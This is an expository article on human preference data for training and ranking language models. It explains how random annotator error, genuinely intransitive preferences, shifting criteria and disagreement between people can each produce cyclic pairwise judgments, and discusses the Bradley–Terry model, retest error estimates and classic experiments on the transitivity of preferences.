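# Telling annotator error apart from intransitive, context-dependent and conflicting human preferences

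## What can conflicting judgments mean?

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use human judgments to train and rank their models. The usual judgment is a pairwise comparison, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Annotators often contradict one another and occasionally contradict themselves. A contradiction may be a mistake, but it may also come from consistent preferences that don't fit any ranking, from a question whose meaning changed between judgments, or from people who want different things. All of these can produce identical data, so telling them apart is a measurement problem, which psychologists and economists had been working on for decades before anyone compared chatbots.

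Suppose the prompt is "My landlord won't return my deposit. What should I do?" Response A tells the tenant in three sentences to write a letter, set a deadline and then go to small claims court. Response B gives the same advice with some explanation of each step. Response C is a full guide, with the legal background, the evidence to gather and a draft letter. In the recorded comparisons, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

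No ranking of the three responses agrees with all three labels. Preferences are *transitive* if whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Choices form a *cycle* if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The cycle in these three labels could have arisen in at least four ways.

In the simplest case, a single annotator who likes short answers would rank the responses A, B, C, but clicked the wrong side of the screen on the last comparison, between A and C. The *error rate* is the probability that a person's recorded choice is the opposite of their true preference. Even someone who knew that the annotator had made exactly one mistake could not tell which label was wrong, because reversing any one of the three gives a consistent ranking (A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B).

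A cycle can also arise without any mistake. Suppose an annotator prefers the shorter of two responses when they cover roughly the same ground, and the fuller one when it covers far more. A and B are close in coverage, so the annotator picks A, which is shorter. B and C are also close, so B wins. But C covers far more than A, so C beats A. The annotator would give the same three answers next month. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical treatment of learning from preferences, explains that, in general, cycles appear when different attributes dominate different comparisons.

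A third possibility is that the criterion changed between comparisons. In the first two, the annotator judged how easily a worried tenant could take in the text, and preferred the shorter response each time. In the third, the question on the form was which response was more "complete", and the annotator chose C. Either criterion, applied throughout, would have given a transitive ranking (A, B, C for ease of reading and C, B, A for completeness), so the cycle arises only because answers to two different questions were recorded in the same column.

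The conflicting judgments may also come from different annotators. Ines wants brevity and ranks the responses A, B, C. Tom finds A too thin and ranks them B, C, A. Ruth wants the full guide or, failing that, something she can read in ten seconds, so she ranks them C, A, B. Ines compared A and B and chose A, Tom compared B and C and chose B, and Ruth compared C and A and chose C. Together these choices form a cycle, even though each annotator has a transitive ranking and reported it correctly. If all three had judged every pair, the majority preferences would have formed the same cycle, which is Condorcet's paradox.

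### From a click to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people will probably prefer. The developer samples two or more responses to each of many prompts, usually from a recent version of the model in training, and annotators say which they prefer. The developer uses these labels to fit a *reward model*, a second model that gives each response to a prompt a single score. The developer then trains the language model further to produce responses with higher scores, with a penalty for changing its behaviour too much. The annotators' judgments affect the finished chatbot only through that score.

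Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the collection of preference data as a commercial operation. The developer and data vendor agree on a detailed document of instructions, corner cases and priorities, and the labels arrive in weekly batches. Annotators commonly use a graded scale from "A much better" to "B much better", which doesn't allow ties if it has an even number of points. Developers typically reduce the answer to a binary label before training, so a slight preference for A gets the same label as a strong one. Some projects have annotators rank several responses at once and then split the ranking into pairs. Pairs from one person's ranking can never contain a cycle, even if that person's preferences do, because a ranking is transitive by construction.

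Filtering can also remove contradictions between annotators before training starts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons from Nvidia. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale. The team kept the three judgments that were closest together, averaged them, and dropped the pair if even those three were more than two points apart. They took such a spread to suggest that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something important. The filter therefore discards differences between people along with annotator errors, without distinguishing them.

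A design of this kind measures *inter-annotator agreement*, how often two people give the same answer to the same question. (Wang and colleagues name their filter as one reason agreement in the published data is high.) It does not measure *test–retest agreement*, how often a person gives the same answer to the same question on two occasions, because no annotator sees the same pair twice. Ines, Tom and Ruth would have high test–retest agreement but low inter-annotator agreement, since each would repeat their own answers and still disagree with the others. A careless annotator would be low on both. The annotator with the coverage rule would give the same answers on a retest, including the ones that form a cycle.

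Leaderboards use the same sort of judgment to score whole models. On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, or for "tie" or "both are bad". *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024. The site reveals the models' names after the vote, and only votes cast before then affect the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Each model's overall score combines votes on all sorts of prompts, so a cycle among three models can also arise because the three pairings may have drawn different prompts, such as coding questions for one and poems for another.

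### What one score per response implies

The standard tool for turning comparisons into scores, for reward models and leaderboards alike, is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It takes its name from a paper of 1952, although Ernst Zermelo had already used it in the 1920s to rate chess players. Each option $i$ has one score $s_i$, and

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}, \qquad \log\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)}=s_i-s_j .$$

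The log-odds of one option beating another equal the difference of their scores. The options are models on a leaderboard and responses in a reward model, where the score is a function of the prompt and the response. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, explains that training a reward model amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward.

Because the scores are single numbers, log-odds add along a chain:

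$$(s_A-s_B)+(s_B-s_C)=s_A-s_C .$$

Suppose people choose A over B 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1, and B over C two times in three, which is odds of 2 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing A over C must be the sum of the other two, 1.10 + 0.69 = 1.79, which is the natural logarithm of 6. People must therefore choose A over C with odds of 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. If the true figure were 60%, the model would be wrong, even though most people would still prefer A to C and the majorities would form no cycle. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2021) uses "transitivity" for this stricter property, that two of the probabilities determine the third, whereas the term ordinarily concerns only the direction of a preference.

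Cycles can still occur under the model, at a rate that depends on how close the options are, but each cycle is as likely as its reverse. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that this condition is equivalent to the additive rule. With the numbers above, the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" has probability 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/7 = 1/14, and the reverse cycle has probability 1/4 × 1/3 × 6/7 = 1/14.

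Fitting the model to the deposit example gives all three responses the same score, because each has one win and one loss, so the model predicts 50% for every pair. As Hamilton and colleagues also show, the fit depends only on the number of wins per option, given which pairs people compared. Reversing all three labels therefore leaves the scores unchanged. If the annotator with the coverage rule gave the same three answers a thousand times in a row, the best-fitting scores would still be equal, and the model would still predict 50% for each choice of a perfectly predictable person. A bigger reward model has the same problem, since whatever scores it assigns, the three differences around the circle sum to zero. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point with rock–paper–scissors, whose win probabilities no set of scores can reproduce.

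The Bradley–Terry model can therefore represent contradictory judgments only as the result of chance. In the usual derivation, an annotator perceives each response's score plus a random disturbance and picks the response with the higher total. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the Bradley–Terry formula follows exactly. Normally distributed disturbances give the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which usually fits data about equally well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) accordingly describes the curve that converts score differences into probabilities as encoding "comparison noise".

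Standard reward learning also treats differences between people as noise. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) models each annotator as having their own score for each response, with noise added, but the standard procedure it analyses fits one reward to everyone's pooled labels. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) calls this the "preference homogeneity assumption", meaning that one reward function represents the whole population.

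A user need not believe any of this to find the model useful. Hamilton and colleagues collect derivations that don't involve mistakes, such as one that assumes as little as possible beyond each option's number of wins. Chiang and colleagues point out that, with suitable standard errors, the fitted scores remain a meaningful best approximation even when the formula is false. But the approximation has to be checked, and *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) observes that the original Chatbot Arena work assumes one score per language model without testing that assumption. The published margins of error don't test whether a single rating can describe the votes either. In the worked example in *Arena-Rank*, the code behind LMArena's leaderboard, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1124 with a 95% interval from 1118 to 1131. That interval measures only how precisely the votes determine the rating.

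### Which remedy fits which explanation

All this would be a technicality if the same repair worked in every case. It does not.

Collecting more labels can correct for slips. If slips are independent and the error rate is below one half, the true choice wins the majority on each pair once there are enough repetitions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, explain that this reasoning requires annotators to share an understanding of what they are judging and hold stable views about it, and the form to record those views without distortion. They think many RLHF tasks with a clear difference in quality plausibly meet these conditions. They also describe the "non-attitude", which resembles a slip, but where the annotator has no preference and picks a response only because the form requires one. Extra labels don't help in this case because there is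 no true preference for the average to converge on.

More labels would only confirm a stable cycle. Representing the cycle requires a model that can give each pair its own probability, which takes many more parameters. Fang and colleagues count n(n−1)/2 free parameters for n options, against n−1 under Bradley–Terry; for the 53 language models in one Arena dataset, that is 1,378 against 52. The training target also has to change, because a cycle has no best response. One proposal, Nash learning from human feedback, treats alignment as a two-player game and looks for a way of responding that no rival beats more than half the time. If the annotator's three choices are equally firm, the solution for the deposit question is to give A, B and C a third of the time each, though such a lottery may not serve the tenant well.

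If the criterion shifted between judgments, the developer should fix the question, because a majority vote between "A over C" and "C over A" would only record how often each criterion was used. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. A developer could ask about these qualities separately or say which one counts. Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that a retest will not reveal a misreading that an annotator applies consistently. They distinguish differences in interpretation from conflicts of values, though both show up as disagreement. The developer should fix the instructions if people read them differently, but personalised models may be the right response if people want different things.

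It is therefore natural to give Ines, Tom and Ruth separate scores, either for each person or for each group of like-minded people. When nobody knows who belongs to which group, a statistician can fit a mixture of several Bradley–Terry models, each with its own scores and its own share of the population. However, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the hidden types of annotator, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses. Collecting more pairwise votes would measure the share of people who prefer A to C more precisely, but would still give one answer for everyone.

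A model that allows cyclic preferences may treat a misclick as a real preference, and a filter that removes disagreement may delete a minority's considered view as an error.

A dataset may also contain more than one kind of contradiction. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, rater expertise and disagreement about values among the things that real labels reflect, and several of them can affect a single label. Ruth wants the full guide, but by the fortieth pair she is tired, and after a run of medical prompts she may be reading "helpful" as "safe". In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert lists "Is disagreement noise or signal?" among the field's open questions. Most sizeable datasets probably contain both, and developers need to know how much of each.

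## How many contradictions does random error produce?

Every set of human judgments contains some random error, so researchers need other explanations only for the contradictions that error can't account for. They can't determine the error rate if each person answers each question only once, because a mistaken label looks the same as a sincere one. They can estimate it by asking the same person the same question twice.

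### From repeated answers to an error rate

Suppose an annotator has a true preference between two responses, still has it when the question comes round again, and has the same error rate $e$ on each occasion, independently. The two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, so test–retest agreement is

$$a=(1-e)^2+e^2=1-2e(1-e), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad e=\frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

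When an annotator judges the same pair twice, the two answers differ if exactly one of them is an error. An annotator who makes no errors gives the same answer both times, while one who guesses does so half the time. When errors are rare, the share of answers that change is nearly twice the error rate. For example, an error rate of 5% changes 9.5% of answers.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an October 2026 experiment in which people compared two chatbot answers to queries from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. The formula then gives e = (1 − √0.36)/2 = 0.20, so about one label in five would be the opposite of what the person preferred.

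Seventy-five comparisons are too few to estimate the error rate very precisely. The 95% interval for agreement runs from 57% to 77%, which corresponds to error rates from 0.32 down to 0.13. This interval is too narrow because it assumes the comparisons are independent. They came from only ten people, and one careless participant could account for several of the changes.

The formula also assumes a forced choice, but the form let participants answer "about the same". All 75 original answers favoured one response, so a participant who moved to "about the same" would count as having changed their answer. If half of the 24 changes were moves to "about the same", agreement among the remaining comparisons would be 51 out of 63, or 81%, and the error rate would be 0.11.

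Agreement was higher for strong preferences. Participants who had first called a response "much better" favoured it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%, or e = 0.15), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%, or e = 0.29) for "slightly better". People probably do make more errors when the responses are similar in quality, but the gap of 15 percentage points has a standard error of 11, so it could be chance. Because of this gap, the researchers tested their reward models only on the strong preferences. Their best model predicted 72.8% of these correctly, which they describe as approaching the retest figure of 73.9%. The ceiling is higher, at 1 − e, or about 85%. A model that predicted every true preference correctly would disagree with a label only when that label was wrong, whereas two labels can disagree because of an error in either one.

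*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) found similar rates for labels on single texts. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled 50 texts for each of four tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. They gave the same label 74.2% of the time overall and 74.4% of the time when judging whether a text was offensive. That question had two possible answers, so 74.4% agreement implies an error rate of 0.15. The team had picked texts on which earlier annotators disagreed, so ordinary texts would probably produce fewer changes. Each worker's agreement with their own earlier labels fell between 67.5% and 81.5%, so a few careless workers can't explain the result.

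The same workers agreed with one another 66.7% of the time. If random error were the only source of contradictions, workers would agree with one another about as often as with themselves, because error would lower both rates equally. The 7.5-point gap between the two rates suggests that the workers also differed in stable ways, although some of it may come from workers remembering their earlier answers.

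Few studies measure how often annotators agree with themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that reported it, over half of them about machine translation. PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, also contains exact repeats, and Ghafouri and colleagues found some large swings in it. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) observe that existing benchmarks for generated text have no self-agreement data for their human annotations. They measured self-agreement for language models acting as judges by running the models repeatedly. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, the most reliable of three models gave the same verdict on all three runs in 61.3% of cases. Any two of its runs therefore agreed at most 74% of the time on average, which is close to the human figures.

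### From an error rate to a share of cycles

Take Ines, who ranks the three answers about the deposit A, B, C, and suppose she judges all three pairs with the same error rate. Her labels form the cycle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" if she slips only on A and C, which has probability $(1-e)^2e$. They form the reverse cycle if she slips on the other two pairs and gets A and C right, which has probability $e^2(1-e)$. The total is

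$$(1-e)^2e+e^2(1-e)=e(1-e).$$

At an error rate of 0.20, a person with perfectly transitive preferences produces a cycle in 16% of triples. Someone who answers at random produces a cycle in only 25%, and so still looks transitive in 75% of triples.

The expected share of triples with a cycle, e(1−e), is exactly half the share of answers that change on a retest. In the memory study 32% of answers changed, so 16% of triples should contain a cycle. The interval for agreement gives a range of 11% to 22%.

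The annotator with the coverage rule, whose true preferences are cyclic, would have the same retest agreement as Ines at the same error rate, but would produce a cycle in 52% of triples (0.8³ with no slips plus 0.2³ with three). When one person judges many triples, 52% is easy to tell from Ines's 16%, but cyclic preferences are much harder to detect in a crowd. If one annotator in ten had them and the rest were like Ines, the overall share of cyclic triples would be 19.6%, which error alone could easily produce given the uncertainty about e.

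With more than three options the triples overlap, and listing them by hand soon becomes tedious. Kendall and Babington Smith showed in 1940 how to count the cycles of three, or *circular triads*, from the number of wins alone. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one option beats both of the others, while in a cycle none does. An option with $s_i$ wins beats both others in $s_i(s_i-1)/2$ triples. Subtracting these from the total leaves the number of cycles among n options:

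$$T=\binom{n}{3}-\sum_{i}\binom{s_i}{2}.$$

Suppose Ines ranks five responses from A to E and judges all ten pairs, making one slip by choosing E over A. The responses then have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins respectively. There are ten triples, so T = 10 − (3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 3. A and E form a cycle with each of the three responses between them. If she had slipped on A and B instead, the wins would be 3, 4, 2, 1 and 0, and T = 10 − (3 + 6 + 1) = 0, because swapping two neighbours produces another ranking. Counting cycles can therefore miss slips between responses of nearly equal quality, which are probably the most common kind.

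Kendall and Babington Smith also turned the count into a *coefficient of consistency*. They divided T by its largest possible value, which is n(n²−1)/24 for odd n and n(n²−4)/24 for even n, and subtracted the result from 1. The slip on A and E gives 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, a low score for one mistake in ten judgments. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the score also depends on the number of options: if a fixed share r of triples are cycles, it falls towards 1 − 4r as options are added. With cycles in 16% of triples, it would be 0.68 for five options and close to 0.36 for a very large number, although the annotator is no less consistent.

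### The direction of a cycle

Ines is more likely to produce one of the two possible cycles than the other. At an error rate of 0.20, the cycle that takes one slip appears in 12.8% of triples, four times as often as the cycle that takes two slips (3.2%). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two would be equally common because the score differences around a cycle sum to zero.

If a researcher gave Ines a thousand such triples and found about 128 cycles in one direction and 32 in the other, they could reject the Bradley–Terry model. But they would be wrong to reject transitivity, because Ines's preferences are transitive by construction.

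The two accounts differ over A and C. With equal error rates, Ines picks A over C 80% of the time, the same rate as for A over B and B over C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds of 4 to 1 on each of those neighbouring pairs imply odds of 16 to 1 on A over C, an error rate of only 6%. She would then produce each cycle in 3.8% of triples, or 7.5% in total, less than half the rate with equal errors. Which account is more realistic depends on why people make errors. Someone can click the wrong button on any pair, but they are more likely to misjudge quality when two responses are close in quality.

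Error can also concentrate on the pair at the ends of the ranking. A three-sentence answer and a full guide differ in so many ways that Ines may find them the hardest to compare. If she were always right about A and B and about B and C, but did no better than chance on A and C, half of her triples would be cycles, all in the same direction. Researchers therefore can't use the overall share of cycles to refute transitivity unless they also know the error rate on each pair, which the true-and-error model estimates from repeated choices.

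### Why the error rate varies

Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (*Compare without Despair*, 2024) tested whether people judge less consistently when outputs are alike. For each news article or dialogue, they sampled five summaries from each of two language models. They defined *separability* as the similarity among one model's own summaries (whichever model's was higher) minus the similarity between the two models' summaries. It is near zero when a reader could hardly tell which model wrote what.

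Ghosh and colleagues had raters judge five pairs of summaries per text. Each pair had one summary from each of two models, and raters could also express no preference. They collected 600 sets of five judgments and called a set inconsistent if the rater favoured each model at least once. Most sets were inconsistent at a separability of 0.2 or less, and fewer than half were at about 0.4. On news articles from CNN/DailyMail, raters picked the same model in all five pairs 46% of the time.

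The five pairs contained different summaries, however, so a rater who favoured one model in the first pair and the other in the second may have been right both times. The 46% figure also sounds worse than it is, because five answers are less likely to all match than two. If raters had to choose one summary from each pair and had a stable preference for one model, an error rate of 0.14 per pair would be enough to produce that figure.

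*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI study of RLHF, reports how agreement between people varied with the difficulty of the comparison. Researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries sampled from the same model, and about 80% on the easiest, between a model's summary and a human one. Agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. It also depended on skill. Across all labellers and types of comparison, agreement ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient people on the hardest pairs, to about 85%.

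In the same project, a single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labellers did so 77% of the time. If everyone has the same true preferences and independently makes mistakes at the same rate, 72% agreement implies an error rate of 17%. The majority of three should then match a researcher 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%. But the figures would be the same if nobody made mistakes and 17% of people sincerely held the minority view on each pair. Researchers would have to ask the same people again to tell which explanation is true.

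*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset has far more pairs of similar responses than the other preference datasets it compared. The paper's researchers flipped a growing share of the labels in each dataset and trained reward models on the results. With HH-RLHF, the models' predictions approached 50% sooner than with most of the others, which the researchers took as a sign that its labels may have been noisier to begin with. Sincere disagreement over similar responses could have had the same effect.

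Fatigue should raise the error rate too. If it climbs from 0.10 to 0.30 over a session, the expected share of cyclic triples rises from 9% at the start to 21% at the end. Choosing better annotators may not avoid the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural variables explained little or none of the variation in how inconsistently people rated harmful prompts. Inconsistency also persisted among people who passed attention checks.

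When the error rate varies between pairs, the retest formula underestimates its average. Suppose an annotator is certain about 36% of pairs and chooses at random on the other 64%. On a retest, they would repeat their choice on all of the certain pairs and half of the rest, giving the same 68% agreement as in the memory study. Their average error rate is 0.32, but the formula gives 0.20. Cycles would make up 16% of triples if the random-choice pairs came in complete triples, or 22% if they were scattered at random.

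### What repetition misses

An annotator who remembers their first answer may repeat it. If this happened on a quarter of the pairs, 68% agreement would imply an error rate of 0.31. In most of the papers that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed, annotators appear to have relabelled items within the same session, when memory is freshest. Two studies in the review found that consistency fell as the gap between labels grew. One compared gaps of a few minutes with gaps of up to a few days, and the other compared a week, two weeks and a month. Fading memory would explain this, and would make error estimates from the longer gaps more trustworthy. But people may also have changed their minds, which the formula would count as error.

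Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to learn why labels vary by measuring both self-agreement and inter-annotator agreement. In their scheme, a question is subjective if annotators agree with themselves but not with one another. If annotators agree with neither themselves nor one another, the question is ambiguous or difficult, or the annotators are doing poor work. The researchers tested this by having two experts label the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. These labels did not explain the agreement rates, and the experts often disagreed about which label applied. The scheme may still be right, since the sample was small and the experts' labels were a poor standard to test it against.

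A retest also cannot replace a count of cycles. An annotator who invented a new random ranking at each session would never produce a cycle within a session, but would change half their answers between sessions. One with a fixed cyclic preference and no errors would produce the same cycles at every session and never change an answer. Pokharel and colleagues found a milder version of this difference in language models that prioritised homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Of three models, Llama produced the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable from one run to the next. Pokharel and colleagues also point out that neither measure detects perfectly consistent bias in a judge.

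Consistent biases can also produce cycles. Suppose an annotator picks the response on the left whenever two are about equally good. If A, B and C are about equally good, and the form shows A to the left of B, B to the left of C, and C to the left of A, the layout will make the annotator's choices form a cycle. Like the cycle from the coverage rule, it will recur in every retest with the same layout. Swapping the sides in the retest would expose it, because the annotator would then choose the other response in each pair.

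A judge can be perfectly repeatable without being more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier turned off random sampling in their language-model judges so that each would always give the same rating. When the task was to spot factual errors in summaries, the best judge's accuracy against human labels was 79.2% with sampling off. With sampling on, its accuracy averaged 79.4% over single runs and reached 80.6% when they took the majority verdict of three runs.

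## Do individuals have intransitive preferences?

The annotator with the coverage rule prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Psychologists have been looking for real people with preferences like these since the 1950s. They mostly use gambles, because they can set a gamble's attributes exactly and offer the same choice dozens of times. Some people probably have cyclic preferences some of the time, but less often than their recorded choices suggest, and researchers still disagree about how often.

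### Tversky's experiment

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, thought that earlier experiments had found no clear cycles because nobody had designed the options to produce them. He started from a rule called the *lexicographic semiorder*, in which a person chooses the option that is better on the most important attribute, unless the difference is small, in which case they decide on a second attribute. In his example, an employer picks the more intelligent of two job applicants unless their IQ scores are within three points of each other, and then picks the more experienced one. If three applicants have IQs of 120, 122 and 124, and those with lower IQs have more experience, the employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first. The coverage rule works the same way, with coverage in place of intelligence and brevity in place of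 experience.

Tversky built five gambles to exploit this rule. The first offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00. Each gamble after that had a 1/24 higher chance of winning and a prize 25 cents smaller, so the last offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Cards showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbours, but the better chance when comparing the first gamble with the last.

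Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and invited back the eight whose choices had roughly followed this pattern. Once a week for five weeks, they judged each of the ten pairs four times, for a total of 20 choices per pair, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their answers. One participant chose the larger prize in 75% to 85% of comparisons between neighbouring gambles, but chose the last gamble over the first 85% of the time. For six of the eight, the majority choices formed a cycle somewhere along the chain. When Tversky explained transitivity to them afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences had been transitive.

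As Tversky pointed out, selecting participants this way doesn't affect whether a given person's choices are cyclic. But the figure of six out of eight can't be used to estimate how common such people are. The number who met the screening criterion also depended on the spacing of the gambles. When Tversky ran a similar screening with 36 other students and three sets of gambles, 13 of them met the criterion with the original set, six when he doubled the steps in probability, and eight when he cut the steps in prize money to ten cents.

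### Transitivity for people who vary their answers

Someone who chooses A over B 15 times out of 20 has not given a single answer that could be transitive or intransitive, so researchers apply the idea to probabilities. Let P(AB) be the probability that a person chooses A over B, and suppose that P(AB) and P(BC) are both at least one half. There are three common requirements for P(AC):

- *Weak stochastic transitivity*: P(AC) is at least one half.
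- *Moderate stochastic transitivity*: P(AC) is at least as large as the smaller of P(AB) and P(BC).
- *Strong stochastic transitivity*: P(AC) is at least as large as the larger of the two.

Suppose a person chooses A over B 75% of the time and B over C two-thirds of the time. Choosing A over C 60% of the time would satisfy only the weak condition, 70% would also satisfy the moderate one, and 80% would satisfy all three. The Bradley–Terry model is stricter still, since it requires a single rate, about 86%.

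A person with one fixed ranking and an error rate below one half on every pair always satisfies the weak condition, because they choose the higher-ranked response more often than not. They may still violate the other conditions. Suppose Ines ranks A above B and B above C. If she always chooses A over B and B over C but guesses between A and C, she chooses the higher-ranked response 100%, 100% and 50% of the time, which meets only the weak condition. Tversky therefore tested the weak condition and took a violation as evidence of something other than error.

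He calculated that five of the eight participants violated it significantly, but he used a standard chi-square test, which doesn't apply when the best-fitting probabilities lie on the edge of what a hypothesis allows. That happens here because a transitive model fits a cyclic majority best by setting one or more of the rates to exactly one half. Someone with rates of one half on all three pairs is indifferent, and with an odd number of choices per pair, their majorities would form a cycle a quarter of the time by chance.

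Iverson and Falmagne worked out the correct distribution in 1985 and found that only one violation was significant. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, report this result and add that hardly anyone noticed it. They found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper in the previous 20 years, but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's. In 2005, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson reached the opposite conclusion from the 1985 paper, using a Bayesian comparison that favoured Tversky's account, though the models they compared did not include the one Regenwetter and colleagues prefer.

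### The mixture bound

That model assumes a different reason why people vary their answers. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a student who offers his adviser two of three meeting places at a time. In each pair, she prefers one place two times in three: the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. These choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, even though she always picks the closer place. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking of the places by distance changes from day to day, but each day's ranking is transitive.

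A *mixture model* assumes that a person always chooses according to some transitive ranking, but that the ranking can differ from one choice to the next. P(AB) is then the total probability of the rankings that put A above B. No ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A all at once, so each ranking agrees with at most two of these three choices. Averaging over rankings gives

$$P(AB)+P(BC)+P(CA)\le 2 .$$

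The adviser's rates add up to exactly 2, which the bound allows. Rates of 0.8 around the cycle add up to 2.4, so no mixture of transitive rankings can produce them. Five options have 20 such inequalities, counting both directions around each triple, and any set of choice rates that satisfies all of them can be produced by some mixture. With six or more options, the inequalities are still necessary but no longer sufficient.

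Choices can satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and violate the bound, or the reverse. Another adviser in the same example chooses both A over B and B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. The majorities are transitive, but the sum around the cycle is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which exceeds the bound of 2. A mixture would require at least 80% for A over C.

Regenwetter and colleagues found that six of Tversky's eight participants broke the bound, but only one did so by more than sampling error could explain. They then ran a new study with 18 unscreened students. One set of gambles updated Tversky's prizes to 2007 dollars, a second offered gambles with equal average winnings, and a third offered gift certificates for things like sandwiches and film rentals. Each person judged every pair 20 times, again with other gambles in between. Four people broke the bound with the first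 set and eight with the second, but only one person, the same in both sets, did so significantly. Nobody broke it significantly with the gift certificates. The test was reasonably powerful. In simulations, it rejected the mixture model for about 77% of randomly chosen sets of probabilities that broke the bound.

Passing the test is weak evidence of transitivity, though. An annotator with a true cycle and an error rate of e follows the cycle on each pair with probability 1 − e, so the sum is 3(1 − e). This exceeds 2 only if e is below one third, so an annotator with a cycle and a higher error rate would still pass.

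Failing the test isn't conclusive either. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) gives the example of a person with the fixed ranking A, B, C who makes mistakes 5% of the time on neighbouring pairs and 25% of the time on A and C. This person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A at rates of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.25, which add up to 2.15, above the limit of 2. The mixture model can't represent this person because it allows for changes of preference but not for errors.

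### Two people with the same choice rates

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objects that choice rates for separate pairs cannot show whether a person's preferences are transitive, whichever inequality a researcher applies. In one of his examples, a person gives transitive answers in all 100 rounds. In another, the person gives cyclic answers in every round, 66 times in one direction and 34 times in the other. The two examples produce almost the same choice rates, about two thirds for each pair around the cycle, and both sets of rates satisfy the mixture bound.

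Suppose Nadia ranks the responses about the deposit like Ines on a third of days (A, B, C), like Tom on another third (B, C, A) and like Ruth on the rest (C, A, B), and never makes a mistake. The annotator with the coverage rule always has the same cyclic preferences but errs a third of the time. Both choose A over B, B over C and C over A two times in three, so we would need more information than these rates to tell them apart.

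If Nadia keeps one ranking for a whole session, her three answers in that session never form a cycle. The annotator with the coverage rule produces the true cycle by making no mistakes, with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, and the reverse cycle by making three, with probability (1/3)³ = 1/27, so a third of that annotator's sessions contain a cycle. Asking each question twice in a session would distinguish the two even more clearly, since Nadia would never change an answer and the other annotator would change 44% of them.

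Suppose that Nadia picks one of her three rankings at random before every comparison. Each of her answers is then an independent draw with a probability of two thirds, as is each answer from the annotator with the coverage rule. Both annotators produce any given sequence of answers with the same probability, so no test that uses only their choices can tell them apart.

| | Rate on each pair around the cycle | Sessions with a cycle | Same answer when asked again in the session |
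|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia, one ranking per session | 67% | 0% | 100% |
| Nadia, new ranking at each choice | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Coverage rule, error rate of one third | 67% | 33% | 56% |

Regenwetter and colleagues assume that choices are independent, as they would be if people drew a new ranking for each choice. Their companion paper, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), explains that this keeps the number of unknown probabilities manageable. Five gambles make ten pairs, and with 20 choices per pair there are 2²⁰⁰ possible sets of data. Treating each round of ten choices as one draw from a fixed distribution still leaves 1,023 unknown probabilities. If all the choices are independent, only ten remain, one for each pair. The researchers put unrelated gambles between the relevant ones to make independence a more realistic assumption.

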